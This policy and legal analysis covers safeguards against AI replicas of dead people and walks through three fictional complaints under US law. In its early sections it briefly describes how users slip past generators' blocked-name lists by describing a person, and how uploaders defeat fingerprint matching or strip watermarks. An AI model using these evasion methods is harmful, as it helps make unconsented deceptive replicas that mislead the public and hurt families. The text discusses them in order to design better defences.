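A generator's simplest safeguard is a list of forbidden names. The software checks each request against the list and refuses any that contain a listed name, such as "Martin Luther King". It can also use a language model to catch misspellings and nicknames.

Users get around lists of blocked names by describing the person instead. A model trained on pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. may produce his face when asked for a Black minister with a moustache speaking at the Lincoln Memorial in 1963. Widening the filter to block that description would also block other ministers and an actor playing King in a film. Careful companies therefore check the finished video as well as the request.

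Voice-cloning services have a different problem, because users can supply a recording without naming anyone. In early 2025, the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested products from six companies and cloned a voice from publicly available audio with four of them, including ElevenLabs. Those four had no effective technical check that the speaker had agreed, and some only asked the user to tick a box.

A stricter voice-cloning service makes the speaker read a new sentence aloud and compares that reading with the recording to be cloned. This works well for living people, but it would block every clone of a dead person, including those an estate has approved, so the company would need a separate procedure for estates.

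### Matching faces and voices

Face-matching software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template. It does the same with each face in a new video and calculates how close each new list is to the template. If the similarity passes a threshold, it reports a match. Voice matching works the same way, using the kind of speaker encoder that voice-cloning software also uses.

A low matching threshold catches more fakes but also flags people who merely look like the dead person. If a platform compared a million new videos a day with a dead senator's face and wrongly matched one in 100,000, it would flag ten innocent videos a day for that senator alone, so a person still has to review the matches.

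Genuine footage takes more work to sort out than lookalikes do. YouTube warns that its tool may show people real clips of themselves, which they cannot have removed under its privacy rules. For a dead president, documentaries and old news reports would probably far outnumber the fakes. Software can check each match for signs of AI, but academic detectors have done poorly on recent fakes of people speaking in public.

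Matching can also miss a replica. A replica of a leader at thirty may not match a reference made from footage of him at seventy, and music can hide a voice. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), YouTube scans each new upload once and does not scan older videos. Even if estates could enrol, they would still have to look for existing fakes by hand.

### Fingerprints for repeated copies

Once a platform has removed a file, it can use a digital fingerprint to recognise later copies. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, but a perceptual fingerprint can also find slightly altered ones. It reduces each frame to a rough pattern of light and dark, so a compressed copy gives nearly the same code as the original, and the platform can treat codes that differ slightly as a match.

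A determined uploader can still defeat matching against earlier copies by mirroring the picture, cropping it heavily or filming it on another screen. Matching also fails when someone uses the same cloned voice to read a new script, because the new video has no earlier copy to match. Adam Streisand, a lawyer who has represented celebrity estates, described enforcement to NBC News as "an almost fifth-dimensional game of whack-a-mole", as quoted by Futurism.

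Families who own copyright in the source footage may be able to use YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with registered works. It can find a fake that puts new words over footage of an old speech, but it will not catch a face generated from scratch. The owner should check that the video is not fair use before asking YouTube to remove it.

### Marks that show where a file came from

A generator can attach signed metadata to a file to show that AI made it. The software hashes the content and signs the hash, together with a statement of origin, using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether someone has altered the content or the statement. The method is reliable only while the signature stays attached to the file.

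Platforms often lose or ignore these marks. In October 2025 reporters at *The Washington Post* uploaded a marked Sora video to eight platforms, and only YouTube disclosed that it was artificial, in a description viewers had to open. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-made posts in an audit.

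An invisible watermark is harder to lose because the generator embeds it in the picture or sound itself, as a pattern people cannot see or hear. It usually survives ordinary compression, though heavy editing can damage it. Visible marks are the easiest to remove, and tools for erasing Sora's moving logo appeared within days of its release.

A mark also cannot show whether an estate agreed to the replica. It is mainly useful to a complainant for identifying the company whose tool made the file. That company may then be able to trace the account and block further replicas, even after the platform has removed the video.

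Neither audit examined how platforms respond to relatives. No published study seems to have measured how often platforms grant requests about dead people or how long they take, so a family cannot tell whether a quick removal like the one Tupac Shakur's estate obtained from Drake is typical.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these safeguards is reliable when people run a model on their own computers. A user can delete the list of forbidden names, switch off the watermark and train the model on more recordings of the dead person. The original developer cannot recall copies of the model, and the user may have no account to suspend.

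A complainant can still approach the website that hosts the model. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image and video models, banned models made to depict real people. Removing a ready-made model of a dead preacher from a popular site would stop casual users, who probably make most mocking clips, but a political party or a skilled fraudster could make another. To stop them, it is better to intervene at the platform that shows the finished video than at the software that made it.

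### Opt-out or prior consent

OpenAI let people depict any dead figure until an estate objected. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that acts for the families of dead celebrities, calls this approach "deeply flawed" because it makes grieving relatives responsible for preventing abuse. They have to find each generator, prove who they are and make a request, and by then copies may have spread widely. The firm has a financial interest because it charges for this work, but the King case supports its complaint, since old videos kept circulating after the estate got what it asked for.

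Requiring consent in advance would prevent some of that harm, but it would have considerable drawbacks. Abraham Lincoln has no living descendants, so a teacher who wanted a replica of him to read the Gettysburg Address would have nobody to ask. A satirist would need permission from the children of the politician being mocked. Consequence's *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* raises a related worry, that AI companies could protect powerful people from ridicule out of fear.

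However, an opt-out system protects history and satire only until the family opts out. OpenAI's pause on videos of King applied to respectful history lessons as well as to the shoplifting videos. Whether the public may satirise a dead leader then depends on whether his heirs are organised enough to complain, which has little to do with free speech. Such a system leaves leaders without heirs open to abuse and lets the heirs with the best lawyers block satire.

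AI companies would do better to restrict replicas according to how they are used than according to whom they depict. They could require prior consent for realistic videos in which a dead person endorses a candidate, confesses to a crime or asks for money, and refuse such videos if nobody can consent. They could allow other historical and satirical uses if the videos carry a lasting mark showing they are synthetic, and let relatives complain about particular videos. Google's rule on deception and TikTok's rule on endorsements already partly take this approach.

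Such a rule would have stopped Golkar from making its Suharto video with a commercial tool that followed it, unless his family had agreed. It would have allowed the fake Apollo 11 announcement by President Nixon, which was made to teach people about deepfakes. Software would sometimes misjudge a request, particularly when a satirist wanted an absurd endorsement. A human reviewer could correct that mistake before anyone saw the video, whereas King's family had to seek a remedy after people had shared the clips.

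## Three complaints worked through, and the rules that would change their outcome

The senator, the preacher and the singer in these examples are fictional. Their families all complain that someone cloned a dead relative's voice without asking, but the legal outcomes are very different. The NO FAKES bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Where the bill's effect depends on dates, we assume that Congress enacts the same text on 1 March 2027.

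### A dead senator backs a candidate

Ten days before an election, a campaign committee calls 20,000 New York voters and plays them a message in the cloned voice of a senator who died in June 2022. It also posts a video, labeled as AI, in which he endorses the committee's candidate. His widow, who inherited everything he owned, objects to both.

The voters have a much better claim over the calls than the widow does. At $500 for each unlawful call to a mobile phone, 20,000 calls could cost the committee $10 million, or up to $30 million if it broke the law knowingly. If 5,000 of the calls went to home landlines and stayed within the limit for political callers, the basic sum falls to $7.5 million. The widow, like anyone else, gets $500 if the committee called her mobile. A lawsuit would not stop the calls in time, because a class action takes months or years and a dialling service with 100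 lines could finish all 20,000 one-minute calls in 200 minutes.

She has no good claim over the video. She may hold a New York right until 2062, but it covers only commercial uses. The replica right is for performers, and the statute exempts "any political campaign". The result would probably be the same if the senator's home had been in California, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the same exemption in that state's law. Under New York's election law, only a candidate whose own voice or likeness appears can seek a court order. A federal false-endorsement claim would require a commercial interest, which she lacks because she sells nothing.

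Her fastest option is to complain to YouTube as a close relative. YouTube would consider that the video shows a public figure endorsing a candidate, but also that it is labeled and political. It might not decide before the vote.

If the senator had instead died in June 2010, before New York's 2021 cut-off, his widow would also lose the commercial right. That would not affect this complaint, because the commercial right never covered campaigns. The loss would matter only if someone used his likeness commercially, such as by selling mugs with his face on them. Her claim fails whichever year he died, because New York gives politicians no replica right and heirs no say over campaigns.

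Under the NO FAKES bill, the widow's rights would depend heavily on the year he died. If he died in 2022, she would hold a federal right until June 2032 without having to show that anyone had used his voice. She could not claim for calls made before the bill became law. If the committee did the same thing afterwards, it would owe her $25,000 per work, assuming a court treats calling 20,000 people as a public transmission. One recording played 20,000 times is probably one work, so she would receive $25,000 for the calls, or $1.25 a call, and another $25,000 for the video. The bill's text, published by GovInfo, also allows punitive damages against someone who knew the conduct broke the law.

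The bill does not define "work", which could matter if the software greeted each voter by name. The widow could then argue that the committee had made 20,000 recordings and owed $25,000 for each, or $500 million. A judge would probably look for a way to avoid that result, but the argument would help the widow negotiate a settlement.

If he died in 2010, she would first have to register. If the law were enacted on 1 March 2027, it would take effect on 28 August, and the special registration window for people who died long ago would close on 26 November. She would also have to show authorised public use of his voice or likeness between 1 March 2025 and 1 March 2027. If the only recordings from that period were free clips in a public archive, she would probably get no federal right, and the committee could use his voice again without breaking this law.

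If she does hold the right, the bill's timetable could keep the video offline until after the election. Suppose she sends a notice ten days before the election and the platform removes the video two days later. Even if the committee sends a valid counter-notice that same day, the platform must wait at least 14 days to restore the video or lose its protection from liability. The earliest it could do so is six days after the election. The committee might later prove that the First Amendment protects the video, but the video would still have been offline for the last eight days of the campaign. A rival campaign could not send a notice itself, but it could encourage a sympathetic heir to send one.

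### A dead preacher asks for money 300 times

A Tennessee preacher died in June 2018 and left everything to his two children. An anonymous account, run from abroad, posts 300 videos of sermons he never gave. Each lasts 15 minutes, is captioned as a newly found recording, and ends with a request for gifts through a payment link.

His children have a strong claim under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects everyone, whatever their profession, and covers requests for donations. They can ask a court to stop the account's owner and to award them their losses and the owner's profits, but the act sets no fixed sum per video. If 400 people each gave $50, the profits would be at most $20,000, and the donors have a fraud claim to the same money.

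But the children don't know whom to sue. They would usually have to file a lawsuit before a judge would order the platform to hand over the owner's details, and a Tennessee judgment may be unenforceable in the country where the owner lives. The payment link is a better lead, because the gifts have to reach a real account. The payment company or a state attorney general may be able to freeze that account within days.

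The NO FAKES bill would put a fixed price on the 300 sermons.

| Defendant | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The account's owner, if an individual | 300 × $5,000 | $1.5 million |
| The account's owner, if an organisation | 300 × $25,000 | $7.5 million |
| A platform that tried in good faith to follow the rules but is still liable | 300 × $25,000 | $7.5 million |
| A platform that made no good-faith effort | 300 × up to $750,000 | Up to $225 million |

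The children are unlikely to collect anything like the last figure. At $5,000 per display, a platform that made no effort would reach the $750,000 limit for one sermon after 150 displays. But a platform that removed the sermons promptly after a notice and followed the bill's other rules would owe nothing. A platform that had registered an agent for notices, and reasonably believed a sermon was not a replica, would owe only actual damages. The captions make that belief easier to defend, since preachers leave old recordings behind. The children's own loss might be close to zero, because the donors lost the money.

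The bill would let them get a subpoena from a court clerk without suing first, which would save time. But the subpoena might produce only a false name and a foreign internet address.

New sermons are a harder problem because fingerprint matching would not catch them. The bill does not limit a notice to one file, so the children could list all 300 sermons in a single notice. But if the owner replaced them with 300 new ones every week, the children would have to identify 15,600 files (300 × 52) a year on each platform. They would need to send 52 notices if the platform accepts lists, or 15,600 if its form takes one address at a time.

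They would also have to check what they report, or risk the bill's $25,000 penalty for a careless notice. Watching 300 15-minute sermons a week would take 75 hours, about two full-time jobs. Sampling one minute of each would take five hours, and might be enough when the speaker died in 2018.

The bill also would not require platforms built mainly around users' uploads to adopt a policy of closing repeat violators' accounts. Website hosts, app stores and similar services would need such a policy to keep their protection. An upload platform could remove all 300 sermons, leave the account open and still comply. Many platforms close such accounts under their own rules, but the children could not force them to.

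Both the first federal term and Tennessee's initial ten years would end in June 2028. To keep both rights, the children should put an album of his genuine sermons on sale before then, keep it on sale and file the federal renewal notice. But a longer right would not enable them to find the owner or keep up with the new files, and those two problems decide their case.

### A dead singer sells furniture

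A Californian singer died in 2015. Her estate has registered its claim with the state, and her albums still sell. A furniture chain clones her voice for a jingle in a national advertisement without asking her estate.

Her estate can sue under California's postmortem statute, and so can a record company that had an exclusive contract with her. The statute, as printed by the legal database CounselStack, sets a minimum of $750 for an advertisement, but the estate can instead claim its actual loss, which would normally be the licence fee it would have charged. *A Right to Be Left Dead* reports that advertisers buy "Dead Q" scores, which measure a dead star's continuing appeal, and the estate could use these as evidence of that fee.

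Suppose the fee would have been $180,000. The estate can add the chain's profits from the advertisement. It has to prove only the gross revenue, and the chain has to prove its costs. If the revenue was $400,000 and the chain proves costs of $340,000, the estate adds $60,000, for a total of $240,000. The loser also pays the winner's legal fees.

That figure assumes the estate can recover for the whole country. The statute covers only acts in California, where roughly one American in nine lives, so a judge might allow only a ninth of the total, or about $27,000. For the rest, the estate would need other states' laws or a federal false-endorsement claim, and would have to prove that the public was likely to think the estate had approved the jingle.

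This is still the easiest of the complaints to win. The chain has an address and a reputation to protect, and may withdraw the advertisement within days of a lawyer's letter, as Drake withdrew his Tupac Shakur song. If it refuses, the estate can ask a judge for a preliminary order, which takes weeks.

The NO FAKES bill would mainly remove the geographical limit. The estate could claim the full $240,000 under one federal law, since that is more than the fixed sum of $25,000 per work. Because she died more than ten years before March 2027, the estate would have to register by 26 November, which her album sales would make easy. If it missed the deadline, it would still have its California right until 2085, because the bill preserves state claims that existed on 2 January 2025.

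Where she lived matters most in her case. If she had been domiciled in New York, her death in 2015 would have been too early for any state postmortem claim, however famous she was.

### How eight repairs would work

Scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to close these gaps. The table shows how each would apply to the same complaints, assuming that none of the dead left instructions.

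| Repair | Senator's widow | Preacher's children | Singer's estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer right for heirs | No change | No change now | No change |
| A universal right that covers campaigns | A claim over the calls and video; for a 2010 death, only if retroactive | No change, since they already have a right | A nationwide claim, if the right is federal |
| A dignity right | A claim if the endorsement betrays his record | A strong claim, but the owner is still missing | An order, perhaps without payment |
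| Standing for institutions or listeners | Voters could seek removal of the video | His ministry could share the work | Little change |
| A public enforcer | Possible, but open to political abuse | The most help in tracing the money | Little change |
| An offence of material deception | Possible for the calls, not for the labelled video | Covers the false captions, if police find the owner | Rarely needed |
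| A registry of wishes | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Duties on AI companies | Stops commercial tools from making the endorsement | Stops most sermons at source | The chain would need permission |

### A longer or wider right for heirs

Longer terms of protection would not change any of these outcomes, although they are popular with legislators. The singer's right already runs for decades, the preacher's children have a right they cannot enforce, and the senator's widow needs a different kind of right.

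To help her, New York would have to extend its replica right beyond performers, remove the exemption for campaigns and narrow the one for works of political value. If her husband died in 2010, the state would also have to drop the cut-off date. Even then, she could be sure of only the statutory minimum of $2,000, though a judge might add punitive damages. If Congress passes the NO FAKES bill, New York would be safest making these changes in a law written specifically for election-related replicas, because the bill would not override such a law.

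The best argument for a universal right is that leaders who refused to sell their likenesses should not get less protection than those who agreed, which Georgia's highest court accepted in Martin Luther King Jr.'s case. In *How to Fight Zombies*, Rieder (2025) argues that the interest California law already recognises in preventing the exploitation of a dead public figure's image should extend to digital replicas. California's AB 1836 largely does that for films and recordings, but a Californian senator's family would still have to overcome the campaign exemption.

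The main objection to a universal right is that it gives heirs a veto over political speech. Congress could instead have judges weigh the public's interest in a replica against the right holder's property interest, as Bigman says another federal bill, the NO AI FRAUD Act, would do. The judge would ask whether the use was commercial, whether the person was necessary to the work's main expressive purpose, and whether the replica competed with the right holder's own work or reduced its value.

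The singer's estate would do well under that test, but the senator's widow would probably lose, because the video sells nothing and doesn't compete with anything she licenses. Bigman also objects that the question about expressive purpose would make judges act as art critics.

In *A Right to Be Left Dead*, Mark Bartholomew proposes a much narrower right, which would last twenty years and cover only people who commercially exploited their identities while alive. He thinks twenty years is long enough to prevent a rush to exploit a newly dead star, let studios finish interrupted films and give heirs a reason to collect old recordings. He argues that a longer term would encourage imitations of past stars and leave less room for new performers.

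Under his proposal, the singer's right would end in 2035. The preacher's would last until 2038 if he had traded on his identity, and the senator would probably have no right. Bartholomew designed these rules for entertainment, where his concern about cultural stagnation has some force, but that concern has little bearing on a campaign committee that wants to use a dead man's authority for one election. He points out that laws against confusing commercial uses would still apply, but they would not help the widow, since the committee is not selling anything.

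### A right based on dignity

German law protects what a person stood for as well as the commercial value of their voice. A similar American right would help the widow if the replica endorsed a candidate who opposed causes her husband had fought for, but probably not if it endorsed his own party's nominee. The preacher's children would have an excellent claim, because using his replica to beg for a stranger makes a mockery of his life's work, but they would still have to find the stranger.

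American law offers few models. Rhode Island allows claims over defamatory obituaries, but only if the obituary appears within three months of the death, according to *A Right to Be Left Dead*. Under that limit, none of these families could sue. Bartholomew defends such time limits because they let the public reassess the dead as new evidence emerges.

A dignity right limited to invented words would not restrict biography or criticism. Judges would still have to decide what a dead senator believed, which is hard because politicians change their minds. A judge could decide fairly if the senator had spent thirty years opposing the policy he now appeared to support, but most endorsements will not be so clear.

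### Institutions, listeners and public enforcers

*Beloved Afterlives* proposes "affected-party standing", which would let people connected to a replica seek notice, review, correction or partial removal without giving each of them an equal veto. The proposal mainly concerns memorials made by families, but it would also suit a ministry whose founder someone has cloned, particularly if he left no heirs. But if the church is divided, two groups may each claim to speak for him.

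The same study examined the public documents of 93 products, including AI memorials for people and pets. For 82 of them (88%), it found little information about how to object or get redress. Some companies may have unpublished procedures, but a relative without an account would have trouble finding them.

People who are deceived should be able to ask for removal, but they should not receive fixed damages. At the robocall rate of $500 per person, a video with a million viewers would cost its maker $500 million, although most viewers had lost nothing a court could measure. A removal right would let a voter challenge the video of the senator when his widow couldn't. Opponents might organise thousands of requests, so a platform should treat complaints about the same video as one case.

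Fraud against the preacher's followers is the best argument for a public enforcer. Few donors would hire a lawyer to recover $50, but one attorney general can act for all 400, trace their payments and ask foreign authorities for help. Attorneys general can already do this for fraud, so a new power would mainly affect cases where no money changes hands, such as the senator's video.

Those are also the riskiest cases to give a public enforcer. New York's attorney general is elected, and may belong to the same party as the candidate in the video or to a rival one. An independent body that could act only on replicas that pass as genuine would be safer, but it couldn't help the widow, because the committee labelled its video.

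### An offence limited to material deception

Prosecutors could pursue the deception itself, regardless of who owns the voice. A summary from the California State Assembly describes a bill to extend the state's false-impersonation offences to digital replicas. One of those offences covers anyone who poses as another person and takes money meant for them. It fits cases with a living victim better than the preacher's case, because donors who know he is dead presumably mean their gifts for his ministry. Legislators who want to protect the dead would have to mention them explicitly.

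A better offence would punish anyone who knowingly passes off a realistic replica as a genuine recording to obtain a vote, a gift or a sale. It would cover the preacher's false captions without restricting a biography or an obvious joke. It might cover the robocalls if the committee presented the message as one the senator had recorded before he died. The jingle would be a crime only if the chain pretended the singer had recorded it.

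American courts are more likely to accept an offence with these limits than a ban on all false voices. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The next year Congress replaced it with one that covers only people who lie about certain medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit. A rule about gifts and sales would resemble the replacement, but a court would be more likely to strike down a rule about votes, because a judge might regard the lie as political speech.

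The main objection is that a label would be enough to avoid the offence, even though many people are still influenced by a video they know is fake. The widow would therefore have no remedy over the labelled video. That seems acceptable for a criminal law, because voters who know that the senator never recorded the endorsement can decide for themselves how much it is worth, and prison sentences are a poor way to resolve disagreements about taste.

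### A registry of wishes made in life

Many of these disputes would be simpler if the dead had left instructions. Bartholomew suggests recording abandoned postmortem rights in public registries, so that film-makers know which voices are free to use. He would also consider charging heirs a small annual fee, which would let them end the right by not paying.

A registry could also record refusals, such as "no endorsements" or "no appeals for money", and AI companies could check it automatically. It would replace the family's guesses with the person's own words. But it would have come too late for the senator, the preacher and the singer, and many people who die young will never have registered.

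An entry in a registry of people's wishes about digital replicas would also achieve little unless someone had a duty to obey it. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law that makes online companies follow a user's instructions about accounts after death. *A Right to Be Left Dead* points out that the companies still decide which choices to offer, and can make them hard to use. The registry would need a standard form and a penalty for ignoring an entry.

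Some wishes about replicas should not bind everyone, because a president who registered a ban on all replicas could stop satirists and museums from using his voice or likeness for decades. A ban on replicas that endorse things or ask for money would be easier to justify, since it would stop others from using his authority but would not protect him from criticism.

### Duties on AI companies and platforms

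Most of these repairs take effect only after someone has published the replica. A duty on AI companies could prevent the preacher's 15,600 sermons a year from being made. If a commercial service had to check for permission before making a realistic video of a dead person asking for money, one refusal could block hundreds of requests. Even if 5% of the sermons got through, the children would face 780 a year, or about 15 a week, which they could watch in under four hours.

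The same check would make the campaign committee ask the senator's widow for permission, and the furniture chain ask the singer's estate. The NO FAKES bill would not require this check, because it protects general tools from liability for what their users make. The check would sometimes block satire by mistake, and it would not stop an owner who runs a downloaded model at home.

To deal with those owners, legislators could make a notice apply to an account as well as a file. After a valid complaint about one fake sermon, the platform would hold new uploads in the same voice from that account until a person had checked them. This might delay a church uploading its real archive, and the owner could open another account. But building an audience takes much longer than generating a file, and the children would send one notice per account instead of identifying 300 new sermons every week.
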